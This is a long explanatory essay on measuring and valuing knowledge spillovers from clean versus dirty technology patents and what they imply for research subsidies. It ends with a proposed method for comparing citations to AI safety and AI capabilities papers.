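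Dechezleprêtre and colleagues estimated the premium separately for each five-year period and found that it grew up to 2005. It rose fastest between 1980 and 2000 and was above 50% in the last ten years of their data. This growth is hard to reconcile with a simple version of the idea that clean technologies spill over more because they are new, since every clean technology was getting older.

But the mix of clean technologies also changed. As solar panels and other newer inventions replaced older ones in the clean group, the group could have stayed young even as each technology in it aged. The same pattern could also appear if clean patenting was speeding up relative to dirty patenting. Separate estimates for each technology would help to settle this. If being new matters most, the premium should fade in wind power before solar panels.

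The explanations lead to opposite advice on subsidies. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues write in a footnote that support for clean research, relative to other research, should grow over time. That makes sense if the premium keeps rising. But they also suggest that the premium may come from the novelty of the field. If so, the knowledge-spillover argument for supporting clean research should weaken as the field matures, and a government would then do better to review the subsidy regularly than to commit to raising it.

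Evidence on patents after 2005 is limited. Buzzacchi and colleagues studied patents from 1981 to 2020 and found that green patents receive more citations than others, both directly and through later patents, so the advantage isn't confined to the older data. But their result pools all 40 years, so it doesn't show whether the advantage has grown or shrunk since 2005, and it doesn't compare green patents with fossil technologies. Noailly and Shestalova (2017) did compare renewable energy with fossil power and found larger spillovers from renewables, but their European patent data end in 2006.

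Low-carbon innovation has since slowed, according to Dechezleprêtre, who presented OECD data on climate patents as a share of all patents from 1980 to 2020. If the growth explanation is right, clean inventions from just before the slowdown should have a smaller premium than those from the boom. A falling share doesn't necessarily mean fewer clean patents, though, because patenting as a whole may have grown faster. The premium depends on how quickly clean patenting grows compared with dirty patenting, and a share of all patents doesn't show that.

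Economists can now test this directly, because inventions from 2015 have had well over five years to collect citations. They could compare solar patents from 2000, 2008 and 2015 with fossil patents from the same years, counting the citations each received in its first five years and controlling for both earlier and later patents. The main difficulty would be missing data. Dechezleprêtre warns that the worldwide patent database covers citations very unevenly across patent offices and years, so a premium could seem to shrink just because more clean inventors filed at offices whose citations are poorly recorded.

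## Putting a money value on spillovers

Clean inventions receive about 54% more citations than similar dirty ones, but their spillovers could still be worth less. In a hypothetical example, three later inventors cite a clean patent and each earns $1 million from their own invention, while two later inventors cite a dirty patent and each earns $5 million. The clean patent has more citations, but it contributed to only $3 million of later profit, compared with $10 million for the dirty patent.

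A citation count misses this because it treats all later inventions as equally valuable and, unlike PatentRank, weights every citation equally. To express spillovers in money, an economist has to estimate what each later invention is worth and decide how much of that value to credit to the patents it cites.

### Passing value back through citations

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues propose a formula that does both:

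**spillover value = sum, over all later inventions that cite this one, of (0.14 ÷ number of patents the later invention cites) × (the later invention's private value + its spillover value)**

The private value of an invention is the profit it brings its owner. The formula assigns 14% of each invention's total value to the patents it cites, split equally among them, and attributes the rest to the inventor's own work and other causes. It works like PatentRank, but uses each patent's private value instead of the minimum score that PatentRank gives every patent.

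Suppose that patents B and C both cite patent A, and C also cites B. B and C each have a private value of 10, say in millions of dollars, and nobody has cited C yet. The calculation starts with the newest patent and works backwards:

- C has no citations, so its spillover value is 0.
- B gets half of C's 14%, because C cites two patents: 0.14 ÷ 2 × 10 = 0.7.
- A gets the other half of C's 14%, which is also 0.7, and all of B's: 0.14 × (10 + 0.7) = 1.5. Its spillover value is about 2.2.

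A has twice as many citations as B but about three times the spillover value. B cites only A, so A gets all of B's 14%, including a small part of the value C got from B.

The 2017 draft ranks inventions by PatentRank in its tables and doesn't use this formula to compare clean and dirty inventions in dollars. An appendix estimates the average private value of a patent at about $2.4 million, but the calculation can't be right. It implies that one more patent would raise the average company's stock market value by 85%, even though these companies already have about 250 patents each on average.

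### Whether investors pay more for clean knowledge

Dechezleprêtre and colleagues also looked for evidence of the value of spillovers in share prices. For 10,299 companies in the 2000s, they divided stock market value by the book value of physical assets, then tested whether this ratio was higher when a company's patents cited more clean or dirty patents belonging to other inventors. They used these backward citations as a proxy for the knowledge the company received.

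The regression controls for the company's research spending, its patents and the citations those patents receive. The stricter version also gives each company its own baseline (a firm fixed effect), which compares the company with itself in other years. In that version, the coefficient is 0.149 for clean knowledge and 0.038 for dirty knowledge. The researchers conclude that clean spillovers are worth more to the companies that receive them.

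The two estimates are too imprecise to support that conclusion. Their standard errors are 0.066 and 0.042. If we treat the estimates as independent:

- difference = 0.149 − 0.038 = 0.111
- standard error of the difference = √(0.066² + 0.042²) = 0.078

The difference between the clean and dirty coefficients is 1.4 standard errors from zero, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.26. Only the clean coefficient is significantly above zero, but this doesn't show that the two differ.

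Estimates from the same regression are rarely fully independent. The difference between these two would become statistically significant if their correlation were above about 0.5, but the draft doesn't report the correlation.

The researchers repeated the test on several subsamples and with earlier values of the explanatory variables. The table shows the versions with a baseline for each company, and the intervals are again calculated as if the estimates were independent.

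| Test | Clean | Dirty | Difference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All companies | 0.149 | 0.038 | 0.111 | −0.04 to 0.26 |
| Manufacturers only | 0.171 | −0.018 | 0.189 | 0.00 to 0.38 |
| American companies only | 0.479 | −0.029 | 0.508 | 0.15 to 0.87 |
| Granted patents only | 0.194 | 0.061 | 0.133 | 0.00 to 0.27 |
| Earlier values of the explanatory variables | −0.074 | −0.009 | −0.065 | −0.20 to 0.07 |

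American companies provide the best evidence for a clean advantage. The advantage disappears in the last row, which uses earlier citations to reduce an important problem. During a solar boom, for example, investors may bid up a company's shares in the same year that its engineers file more solar patents, even if the company's value doesn't depend on what the engineers learned. The draft describes all these checks as confirming the main result, but this one doesn't.

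The result also depends on relatively few companies. The average company's patents make 2.9 citations each, of which 0.04 are to clean patents and 0.06 to dirty ones. More than half of the observations have no clean citations.

The size of the effect is also unclear. According to the draft, the coefficient of 0.149 means that a company's value rises by 0.15% for each extra clean citation per patent. But the table labels the variables as logarithms, and if so, the coefficient describes the effect of a percentage increase in clean citations.

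The evidence is better for the general idea that investors notice when a company receives knowledge. Aghdasi and Tagade's *On the shoulders of giants* uses citations between listed American companies to identify whose technology each company builds on. A company's share price rises unusually fast in the weeks when the companies whose technology it builds on receive patents. This supports using share prices to study spillovers, but it doesn't show that clean knowledge is worth more than dirty knowledge.

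### Estimating what each patent is worth to its owner

The spillover formula needs a private value for every patent, including those whose owners aren't listed on the stock market. *Efficient industrial policy for innovation* (Guillard, Martin and colleagues, 2021) estimates these values in two steps.

They begin with values from *Technological Innovation, Resource Allocation, and Growth*, by Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, which studied patents issued to American companies between 1926 and 2010. When the patent office grants a patent to a listed company, investors can revise their estimate of the company's future profits. For example, if a hypothetical company worth $10 billion gains 0.1% relative to the market when its patent is granted, the patent appears to be worth about $10 million. Other news also moves share prices, so Kogan and colleagues use statistical assumptions to isolate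 the patent's effect.

The second step extends these values to all other patents. The researchers group patents by filing date, technology class, number of claims and number of countries where the owner filed. Each patent gets the average value of the listed companies' patents in its group, which must contain at least 30. For example, a university's 2006 drug patent with five claims, filed in seven countries, gets the average value of listed companies' drug patents with the same features.

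Using these values, Guillard and colleagues found many "hidden giants", inventions that rank higher on spillover value than on citations. They are especially common among university patents. A university patent with few citations can still have a large spillover value if the patents citing it are valuable or are often cited themselves.

The share-price values may be a weak basis for comparing fields, though. *Revisiting Stock Market Signals as a Lens for Patent Valuation* finds that the errors in Kogan and colleagues' estimates are negatively related to a patent's true value, so the estimates are probably too low for the most valuable patents and too high for the least valuable ones. The paper concludes that using them to measure differences between groups of patents is "internally inconsistent".

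Averaging over 30 patents reduces errors that are as likely to be positive as negative, but it doesn't solve this problem. If the method understates the value of every valuable patent, it also understates the average for a group of them. Differences between fields would then look smaller than they are.

### From average projects to marginal ones

Even with a perfect value for every patent, a government would need to know more than the value of spillovers per invention to choose which field to subsidise. An invention in one field may cost ten times as much to develop as an invention in another. Companies also already carry out the projects they expect to be profitable, so a subsidy adds only marginal projects, which wouldn't go ahead without it, rather than average ones.

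In *Knowledge spillovers from clean and emerging technologies in the UK*, Martin and Verhoeven (2022) model this choice for inventions made in Britain between 2005 and 2014. In their model, most ideas are worth little and a few are worth a great deal. Developing an idea costs a fixed amount that depends on the field, and inventors develop only the ideas they expect to be worth more than this cost. The private values of a field's patents therefore contain information about the cost and how many ideas fall just below the cut-off.

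Suppose that each project in a field costs £100 and that companies carry out 100 projects a year. The government now offers £1 towards every project, and one more idea, worth just over £99, becomes worth developing. The government pays out £101, of which £100 goes to projects that would have happened anyway. If the additional project creates £20 of spillovers, the return on the subsidy is about 20%. If three ideas had been waiting just below the cut-off instead of one, the return would have been nearly 60%. (All the figures are invented.)

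Guillard and colleagues, who developed the model, find that the return on a subsidy is highest where spillovers are valuable, research is cheap and many ideas are close to breaking even.

Martin and Verhoeven estimate that a subsidy for British clean research brings a return of 3.3% within the UK and 37% worldwide. A £10 million programme would have created £330,000 of value in the UK and £3.7 million worldwide. By contrast, clean research that companies would do without additional subsidy has an average return of about 75% within the UK.

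Nearly all of the gap between 75% and 3.3% is private profit. For each £100 that companies spend on clean research without additional support, they get back about £169 and other British inventors gain about £3. A marginal project only just breaks even with the subsidy, so it makes almost no profit. Its spillovers are about the same, at roughly £3 for each £100.

In the model, much of a subsidy goes to companies for research they would have done anyway. That money moves from taxpayers to shareholders, so the 3.3% doesn't mean that Britain loses the other 96.7%. Collecting the taxes does have costs of its own.

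The estimate is probably too low, partly because many spillovers hadn't happened yet when the data ended in 2014. For inventions from 2005 to 2009, which had at least five years to produce spillovers, the returns are about 6% within the UK and 70% worldwide. Even these figures leave out many later spillovers, since only 15% of the spillovers that inventions from 1990 produced by 2014 had appeared by 1995, and 53% by 2000.

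The model also assumes that companies carry out every project they expect to be profitable. In practice, some can't borrow the money or are unwilling to take the risk. A subsidy that let such a company carry out a profitable project would earn more than 3.3%.

### Returns at home and worldwide

To calculate the return within Britain, Martin and Verhoeven set the private value of every foreign invention to zero and rerun the formula. Foreign inventions stay in the citation network, so British knowledge can still benefit Britain through another country. If A and C in the earlier example were British and B were foreign, A's spillover value within Britain would be 0.14 × (0 + 0.7) + 0.7, or about 0.8. Its worldwide value would still be 2.2.

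The table shows the estimates for several fields. The last column gives the average return within the UK on research that companies would do without additional subsidies.

| Field | Return on a subsidy, within the UK | Return on a subsidy, worldwide | Average return without additional subsidy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean technologies | 3.3% | 37% | 73% |
| Electrical engineering | 2.5% | 45% | 115% |
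| Mechanical engineering | 2.2% | 24% | 89% |
| Chemistry | 2.0% | 25% | 75% |
| Tidal power | 6.7% | 33% | 46% |
| Offshore wind | 6.6% | 59% | 30% |
| Wireless | 4.8% | 75% | 114% |
| Artificial intelligence | 1.5% | 41% | 84% |
| Solar power | 1.1% | 58% | 41% |

Fields rank very differently by marginal returns than by average returns. Offshore wind and tidal power have the highest marginal returns on a subsidy within the UK, but they are near the bottom for average returns. A government that subsidised the fields with the highest average returns would mostly be choosing fields where companies already make good profits.

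The choice between national and worldwide returns matters just as much. Of the 17 narrow fields in the study, solar power has the lowest return within the UK but the third highest worldwide. Artificial intelligence (AI) ranks 15th within the UK and sixth worldwide. By these estimates, subsidising British AI research gives the world 29 times as much value as it gives Britain.

The AI figures describe research from before 2015, so they are weak evidence about today's AI. The researchers chose the patent codes for AI by hand, which gave 11,316 British inventions, about 8% of the British total for the decade studied. The group therefore probably includes a lot of ordinary data processing. The figures also don't separate research that makes AI systems safer from research that makes them more capable.

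Some of the narrow rankings depend on very few inventions, with only 187 for tidal power and 80 for robotics. Returns also change over time. Martin and Verhoeven compared returns within the UK for 128 technology classes in 2000–2009 and 2005–2014, and found a correlation of 0.53. They call this reasonably stable, but the two periods share five years of inventions, so the correlation between separate decades could well be lower.

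Among clean inventions, those that combine technologies for the first time have a return of 4.3% within the UK, compared with 3.2% for the rest. This fits the idea that newness partly explains why clean spillovers are large. In chemistry, though, the less novel inventions have slightly higher returns.

Because so much of the benefit goes abroad, governments acting separately may choose the wrong fields. A British minister who cares only about Britain would pick tidal over solar power, although solar research brings the world nearly twice as much per pound. Using simulations, Martin and Verhoeven (2023) estimate that coordinating clean innovation policy across countries could raise returns by about 25% for the European Union and by over 60% for the world.

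### Why one-eighth does not contradict 54%

The 2023 paper also estimates that supporting clean research brings global returns one-eighth higher than supporting research in general. This figure is not directly comparable with the 54% citation lead, because it measures returns rather than citations.

Clean inventions are cited more than dirty ones, but an untargeted policy funds research in every field, including fields like wireless that have larger worldwide returns than clean technology. Clean research could therefore have much larger spillovers than dirty research and still be only a little above the average for all fields.

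The units also differ. The citation lead is per invention, while the one-eighth is per unit of money spent on a subsidy. Suppose that a clean invention creates 54% more spillover value than another invention but costs 37% more to develop. Each dollar of research then creates 1.54 ÷ 1.37 = 1.12 times as much spillover value, a lead of about one-eighth. (The 37% is made up to show how the two figures could fit together.)

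The one-eighth figure also depends on how many additional projects a subsidy leads to in each field and how valuable the later inventions are, neither of which affects a citation count. Calculating the return on subsidies for dirty research by the same method would be a better check on the citation lead, but the 2022 study has no dirty group. Its other broad fields, such as chemistry and mechanical engineering, mix fossil technologies with many others.

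### How much the assumptions matter

The results depend heavily on the share of value credited to earlier inventions, and there is little evidence about what that share should be. The 0.14 figure comes from a 2016 study of car technology by Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, which estimated how much a company's output of inventions responds to its own past knowledge and to other people's. A 1% increase in the company's own knowledge raised its output of clean inventions by 0.445%, while a 1% increase in outside knowledge raised it by 0.1%. For dirty inventions, the effects were 0.555% and 0.058%.

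The appendix that should explain the next step breaks off, but the figure was probably calculated like this:

- clean: 0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.445) = 0.18
- dirty: 0.058 ÷ (0.058 + 0.555) = 0.09
- average: 0.14

Martin and Verhoeven cite the same car study but use a share of 0.5, because they say it found own and outside knowledge to be about equally important for clean cars. They must have relied on different estimates from that study, since own knowledge is more than four times as important in the estimates above. A share of 0.5 would raise A's spillover value from 2.2 to 8.75 in the example with patents A, B and C.

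Martin and Verhoeven say that changing the share of an invention's value credited to earlier patents has a large effect on estimated returns but leaves the ranking of fields stable. Their claim is about changing the share for every field at once. If clean inventions owe 18% of their value to earlier patents and dirty ones only 9%, the usual method understates the clean advantage by using a single share for both. Most citations come from the same field, so a citation to a clean invention should earn about twice as much credit as a citation to a dirty one, if the later inventions are equally valuable. The evidence for the two shares comes only from cars.

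The share also limits how large spillovers can be. With a share of 0.14, each invention passes back at most 14% of its total value, so all spillovers together can't exceed 0.14 ÷ 0.86, or about 16%, of all private value. With a share of 0.5, the limit is 100%. In the company data that Lucking and colleagues used, however, the social return was about four times the private return, so the net gain to everyone except the funder was about three times the private return. Part of the difference is that they measured companies' output and not just their profits. Still, the formula can help to compare fields but can't show how large spillovers are overall, because the choice of share largely determines that in advance.

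Splitting credit equally among the cited patents is another simplification. If C's inventors got nine-tenths of what they learned from A and a tenth from B, A's spillover value would be about 2.7 instead of 2.2, and B's would be 0.14 instead of 0.7. These errors should mostly cancel out when economists compare large fields, unless inventors in one field habitually cite more patents they didn't need.

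The formula also gives no credit to scientific papers. Solar inventors rely on papers much more than wind inventors do, but the formula still gives the full 14% to the patents they cite, which is probably too much.

Consumer benefits are a much larger omission. Private value is only the owner's profit, which Nordhaus found to be a very small part of what an innovation is worth. If inventors kept the same share in every field, leaving out consumer benefits would not affect the ranking. But suppose a drug and a farming method are each worth $100 million to society, and the drug's owner keeps $20 million while the farming method's owner keeps $2 million. The formula would give the research behind the drug ten times as much credit.

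Profit can also include gains from business stealing, where a company takes sales from its rivals. The formula credits part of a "me-too" drug's profit to the patents it cites, without subtracting what rival companies lose.

The formula also leaves out pollution damage. If a later inventor uses an idea from a hybrid car to make a more profitable petrol engine, the formula counts the profit towards the hybrid patent's spillovers and deducts nothing for any additional emissions. Climate policy also affects the comparison, because investors who expect subsidies for wind farms will pay more for a company with wind patents. Part of the measured value of clean inventions, and of the knowledge behind them, could therefore reflect expected subsidies.

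## Deciding how much research money to move between fields

When a government funds more clean research, the effect on spillovers depends on what the researchers would otherwise have worked on. Moving them from petrol engines probably increases spillovers, but moving them from software may reduce spillovers. The right amount of money to move also depends on how easily researchers can change fields and how quickly returns fall as a field expands.

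### A worked example

The coefficients from Dechezleprêtre and colleagues allow a rough comparison of spillovers per invention. The clean coefficient against dirty inventions is 0.430, so if the spillovers from a dirty invention are set at 1, those from a clean invention are exp(0.430), or 1.54. The clean coefficient against IT is −0.153, so the spillovers from an IT invention are exp(0.430 + 0.153), or 1.79.

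Replacing one dirty invention with a clean one therefore gains 0.54, while replacing one IT invention with a clean one loses 0.25. If a subsidy draws 60% of its new clean inventions from dirty research and 40% from IT, the average gain per clean invention is:

**0.6 × 0.54 − 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.22**

That is less than half the gain from displacing dirty research alone. The subsidy still raises spillovers if at least a third of the displaced inventions are dirty. If the other 40% came from nanotechnology instead of IT, the gain would shrink to about 0.08.

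If the subsidy pays for extra researchers without displacing other research, the gain is the full 1.54, not counting the cost of the extra research. Displacement can therefore matter more than the gap between clean and dirty research.

The example combines results from two separate regressions, which is risky because they cover different inventions and their control variables have different effects. Each extra country in a patent family goes with about 8% more citations in the comparison with dirty inventions, but only 2% more in the comparison with IT. A single regression covering all three fields would be more reliable. The scores also measure spillovers in citations rather than money.

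### Which research gets displaced

Economists call this displacement crowding out. Popp and Newell (2009), in the working paper *Where Does Energy R&D Come From?*, note that assumptions about crowding out explain much of the disagreement between climate models. Nordhaus assumed a fixed supply of researchers, so that new energy research fully displaced other research, and found that the new energy research did little for welfare. Buonanno and co-authors assumed that energy research and other research support each other, and found a stronger effect.

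Popp and Newell studied research spending in 16 groups of American industries from 1983 to 1997. When energy research grew across the economy, industries that did little of it, such as food and paper, did not cut their own research. The results for industries that did a lot of energy research were unclear, partly because the data didn't show how much each industry spent on energy research each year.

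Popp and Newell then used patents to look for displacement within companies. Among 31 companies working on alternative energy, each additional alternative energy patent was associated with roughly one fewer patent of another kind, but this estimate was statistically significant in only some versions of the test. They found no clear displacement among 13 companies working on car technology, though that sample was small.

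These companies held only 11% of the alternative energy patents. Many of the other patent holders were small and specialised. A start-up that makes only solar cells has no other research to give up, but it may hire engineers who would have worked elsewhere, which a comparison of patents within companies can't detect.

Popp and Newell also looked at which research shrank at 12 oil companies. In years when alternative energy made up a larger share of the companies' patents, refining made up a smaller share, with a correlation of −0.70. Shares have to add up to 100%, so some negative correlations are inevitable, but this one was strong. Drilling's share showed a similar pattern between 1973 and 1987.

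This shift probably helped the environment, but it may not have increased knowledge spillovers. Alternative energy patents at these companies received only 7% more citations than refining patents, a difference that could be due to chance. The 54% lead in the larger study comes from comparisons with engines and power-station equipment, not oil refining, so the two results don't conflict. But a government trying to attract researchers from oil companies shouldn't assume it will get the average gain.

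In 2009, Popp and Newell suspected that some companies had dropped other research for lack of money, because companies with higher sales produced more patents. In the published article (2012), they concluded that companies were instead moving to work that had become more profitable. Displacement does less harm in that case, because a company with enough money gives up only projects that no longer look worthwhile, while a company short of money may have to abandon a very profitable one. In both cases, other inventors lose what they would have learned from the abandoned work.

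### How far researchers can move

Carmakers seem able to move from dirty to clean research when fuel becomes more expensive. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) used car industry patents from 80 countries and found that companies facing higher fuel prices, including tax, produced more clean inventions and fewer dirty ones.

This is consistent with Popp and Newell's finding of no displacement among car companies. They counted improvements in the fuel economy of petrol engines as energy patents, so if an engineer moved from fuel-saving engines to hybrids, the number of non-energy patents would stay the same.

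The type of policy may affect which researchers change fields. A fuel tax makes research on petrol engines less attractive, so it should push people out of dirty research in particular. A subsidy for battery research could attract electronics engineers just as easily, and their previous work may have had larger spillovers.

Past research slows a shift between fields. Aghion and his co-authors found that what a company invents depends on its own earlier inventions and on those of others, so a company that has long worked on petrol engines tends to keep working on them. Only about 3% of the inventors in Dechezleprêtre and colleagues' data had worked on both clean and dirty technology. That figure probably understates how many could switch, because inventors with only one patent had little chance to appear in both groups.

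When few researchers can move into a field, some of its new money goes to higher pay. Popp, in an article also called *Where does energy R&D come from?*, cites evidence from Goolsbee (1998) that government research funding raises the earnings of scientists and engineers in the short run. As an invented example, suppose a government raises a field's budget by 30% and salaries, the field's only cost, rise by 20%. The field can then pay for only about 8% more research (1.3 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.08). Popp recommends steady funding increases rather than sudden surges, because steady increases give more people a reason to train as researchers.

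### How fast returns fall

Even if researchers could move freely, a government wouldn't want to move all of them, because the gain shrinks as more money moves.

To see how much this matters, suppose that clean and dirty inventions bring their owners the same profit, and that both fields turn money into inventions equally well. Investors would then split a fixed budget evenly. Suppose also that a dirty invention's spillovers are worth as much as its profit, and a clean invention's are worth 54% more. If the profit is 1, a dirty invention is worth 2 to society and a clean one 2.54. The best split is:

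**clean spending ÷ dirty spending = (2.54 ÷ 2)^(1 ÷ (1 − λ))**

Here λ measures duplication, as in the growth models. The table shows the result for three values.

| λ | Extra inventions from doubling a field's research | Best share of the budget for clean research | Gain in total value over an even split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 15% | 57% | 0.2% |
| 0.5 | 41% | 62% | 0.7% |
| 0.8 | 74% | 77% | 2.7% |

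The same 54% gap can justify moving 7% or 27% of the whole budget, depending on how quickly returns fall. Citations don't measure this rate, and estimates of the best total level of research spending also depend on it.

The gains are small because the two fields start out fairly close in value, and each extra dollar moved adds less than the one before. But the example leaves out pollution, which could justify moving much more money. It also treats the value of an invention as fixed, although clean research may become more productive as inventors build on earlier clean work.

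### Whether clean research needs help once polluters pay a carbon tax

That last possibility is central to a dispute about climate policy. *The environment and directed technical change* (Acemoglu, Aghion and colleagues, 2012) models an economy that makes goods from clean and dirty inputs. A fixed number of scientists choose which of the two sectors to improve. Improvements are worth more in the more advanced sector, which is initially the dirty one, so scientists work there and keep it ahead.

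Acemoglu and his co-authors conclude that the best policy combines a carbon tax with a subsidy for clean research. The tax cuts pollution now, and the subsidy moves scientists towards technologies that will cut it later. The subsidy can be temporary, because clean technology eventually becomes advanced enough to attract scientists without it. They reach these conclusions without assuming that clean inventions have larger spillovers than dirty ones.

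*A Comment on the Environment and Directed Technical Change* (Greaker and Heggedal, 2012) traced this result to an unusual assumption about patents. In the original model, a patent lasts for one period, which is five years in the simulations, compared with 20 years for American patents. A scientist choosing a field in the model therefore ignores any carbon tax that will apply after the patent expires.

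Greaker and Heggedal let inventors earn profits until somebody invents something better:

**expected profit = chance of success × sum over future periods of (chance that nobody has replaced the invention × discounted profit in that period)**

In an invented example, a rising carbon tax cuts the profit on a dirty invention from 10 to 6 and then 2 over three periods, while the profit on a clean invention grows from 6 to 8 and then 10. With one-period patents, the scientist compares 10 with 6 and chooses dirty research. If both inventions earn profits for all three periods, she compares 18 with 24, before discounting, and the tax alone is enough to make her choose clean research.

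In Greaker and Heggedal's main simulation, the best carbon tax moves every scientist to clean research from the start, without a subsidy. The simulation assumes that clean and dirty inputs are very close substitutes, with an elasticity of 10, so a 1% fall in the relative price of clean inputs raises their relative use by about 10%.

With an elasticity of 3, clean technology starts much further behind, and the best policy in the simulations again includes a temporary subsidy. Once all the scientists work in the clean sector, all new inventions appear there, so clean inventors also risk losing their profits to a better patent, while dirty inventors don't. The subsidy compensates clean inventors for that risk, and the carbon tax deals with the pollution.

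How easily clean energy can replace dirty energy is therefore crucial. Greaker and Heggedal defend the high elasticity by arguing that electric cars and petrol cars provide nearly the same service. The argument is weaker for electricity because, unlike gas plants, solar panels can't generate power at night.

Their model also leaves out duplicated work and learning between clean and dirty technologies. Greaker and Heggedal write that they would be surprised if research subsidies had no role in a model that included these. Their main objection is that the original paper gives the carbon tax too small a role.

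Later work moved back towards supporting clean research. Greaker, Heggedal and Rosendahl (2018), in *Environmental Policy and the Direction of Technical Change*, conclude that governments should give it priority, using a model in which future carbon taxes affect scientists' choices and returns fall as research expands.

Patent length also affects how a subsidy should change over time. *Linking Environmental and Innovation Policy* finds that the best research subsidy is constant if patents last forever, but that the subsidy for research on cutting pollution should start high and fall if patents expire. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues suggest the opposite, that support should grow.

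Larger spillovers from clean technologies are a separate reason for a subsidy, since even a rising carbon tax doesn't pay inventors for what others learn from them. Dechezleprêtre and colleagues report that Greaker and Heggedal can get results similar to the original ones, even with long-lived patents, if clean technologies have larger spillovers. The citation evidence therefore supports the policy Acemoglu and his co-authors recommend, but for a reason that isn't in their model.

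### From measured spillovers to a subsidy

A government can avoid some of these unknowns by setting subsidy rates instead of moving a fixed amount of money. Suppose a project costs a company $100 and creates $20 of spillovers. Society gains if the project earns the company more than $80. With a $20 subsidy, the company will go ahead in exactly those cases, so the best subsidy equals the spillover. If a clean project of the same cost creates 54% more spillovers, its subsidy should be about $31.

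With subsidies of $20 and $31, companies decide how many engineers to move and stop when the remaining clean projects aren't good enough, so the government doesn't need to know in advance how fast returns fall. But this works only if other fields also receive the right subsidy. If the right subsidy for IT projects is $36 and they get nothing, a $31 subsidy for clean research could draw engineers away from more valuable work.

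The rule also requires spillovers measured in money per project, while the 54% is a difference in citations per invention. Martin and Verhoeven's estimates are in money, and they suggest a smaller preference for clean research. But the one-eighth advantage they estimate over untargeted support only indicates where an extra pound would do more good, not the best final subsidy. The affordable rate may be lower than the full spillover, because taxpayers' money has other uses and much of any subsidy goes to projects that companies would have carried out anyway.

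Dechezleprêtre and colleagues argue that when a government can't afford large enough subsidies, or can't pick good projects, the larger spillovers from clean technologies justify stricter carbon pricing and regulation than pollution alone would. The higher carbon price then encourages some of the clean research that larger subsidies would have encouraged.

### Allocating research across a network

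Splitting research into clean, dirty and IT hides how these fields depend on each other. Suppose people buy cars and phones but never buy batteries on their own, and car and phone designers rely heavily on battery research. A government that funded research in proportion to sales would give batteries nothing, and progress in cars and phones would slow.

*Innovation Networks and R&D Allocation* (Liu and Ma, 2021) models this problem for a whole economy. It uses patent citations to map which sectors build on which others, then works out how to divide research between them. A government that cares about long-term growth should spend more on sectors at the centre of the network, whose inventions help many other sectors directly or indirectly. PatentRank also counts indirect influence, but it doesn't show how much research a field should get.

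A country should spend less of its research budget on central sectors if it learns a lot from abroad. For example, a country that can use Japanese battery research can spend more of its research money on cars and phones. This makes sense for one country, but if every country relied on the others for battery research, the world would do too little of it.

Liu and Ma estimate that Japan divides its research between sectors more efficiently than any other advanced economy, and that the United States could raise welfare by more than 19.6% by matching it. The gains in the two-field example are at most 2.7%, but that example ignores how inventions help later research, while Liu and Ma's model covers many sectors and counts the effect on long-term growth. They use citations to measure how much research in each sector builds on research in others, so differences in citation habits could lead a government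 to put money into the wrong sectors.

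## Comparing citations to AI safety papers and AI capabilities papers

No published study appears to have compared citations to AI safety and AI capabilities papers in the way that Dechezleprêtre and colleagues compared citations to clean and dirty patents. Most of their method would carry over. An economist would collect AI papers, sort them by field and test whether safety papers receive more citations than similar capabilities papers. The main change would be to also record which papers the citations come from, because an idea from safety research can help people make AI systems more capable as well as less harmful.

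### Why papers rather than patents

AI researchers publish many of their methods in papers without patenting them. Some safety research, such as testing whether a chatbot will help someone build a weapon, produces little that a company could patent or sell. Counting patents would therefore probably miss a larger share of safety research than of capabilities research.

Papers also appear sooner than patents. Patent offices usually publish an application 18 months after filing, while a researcher can post a paper online the day she finishes it. This matters because most AI safety research is very recent. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, found 2,182 safety papers at ten major conferences between 2020 and 2025, and 85% of them came from the last two years. A two-year citation count is more realistic than a five-year one, as the patent study uses, because five years would leave out nearly the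 whole field.

Unlike patents, papers have no examiner who adds citations, and leaving a citation out has no legal consequences. But authors sometimes cite a paper to please a reviewer, or because everyone else cites it. Papers also have no owner whose profits could be used to value them, so spillovers would be measured in citations rather than money.

The same work often appears as an online preprint and later as a conference paper, and these versions should count as one paper, like the patents in a family. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) left out preprints partly to avoid counting papers twice. Merging the versions would also avoid double counting, and would keep safety research that never reaches a conference.

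### Sorting the papers

Some AI research belongs in a middle group, much as grey technologies did in the patent study:

| Class | What the result mainly helps people do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Make AI systems less likely to cause harm | Tests for help with weapons; controls on a system that might ignore its instructions |
| Mixed | Both | Learning from human feedback, interpretability, robustness |
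| Capabilities | Make AI systems do more, or do it more cheaply | New model designs, cheaper training |

Learning from human feedback means training a system on people's ratings of its answers. Interpretability is the study of how a system works inside. Robustness research is the study of how to keep a system working when its inputs are unusual or someone is trying to trick it.

Under the table's definitions, about 59% of the papers Silva counts as safety research would be mixed: 35% are about interpretability, 18% about alignment training (the closest category to learning from human feedback) and 6% about robustness to attacks. The study should report separate results for safety against capabilities, mixed against capabilities, and safety against mixed, because moving the boundary could change the results a lot.

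The people sorting the papers should judge what each paper's result is useful for and record the authors' stated purpose separately. They shouldn't see the citation count or the authors' names, since knowing that a paper came from a famous safety laboratory could influence them.

Researchers have used three methods to find safety papers. Roytburg and Miller searched titles and abstracts for 114 safety keywords and 102 AI ethics keywords, then had a language model check the matches. Keywords alone are unreliable because a word like "alignment" can mean making an AI system follow human values or lining up two images.

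*Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, starts with groups of papers linked by citations and looks for groups with many papers on robustness, interpretability or reward learning. This is a sensible way to find safety research, but using it to define the field would bias a citation study. If papers count as safety research because safety papers cite them, safety papers will seem to cite each other a lot regardless of what the researchers learned.

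Silva used a language model to classify all 69,290 papers in the sample as safety, ethics, reliability or general machine learning, based on their titles and abstracts. This avoids the circularity and handles words with two meanings better. The same approach would work with the three classes above.

### Measuring whether sorters agree

Two sorters can agree often just by chance. If 95% of papers belong to one class, two people who put every paper there will always agree, even if neither has read anything. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

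**kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)**

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the amount expected by chance.

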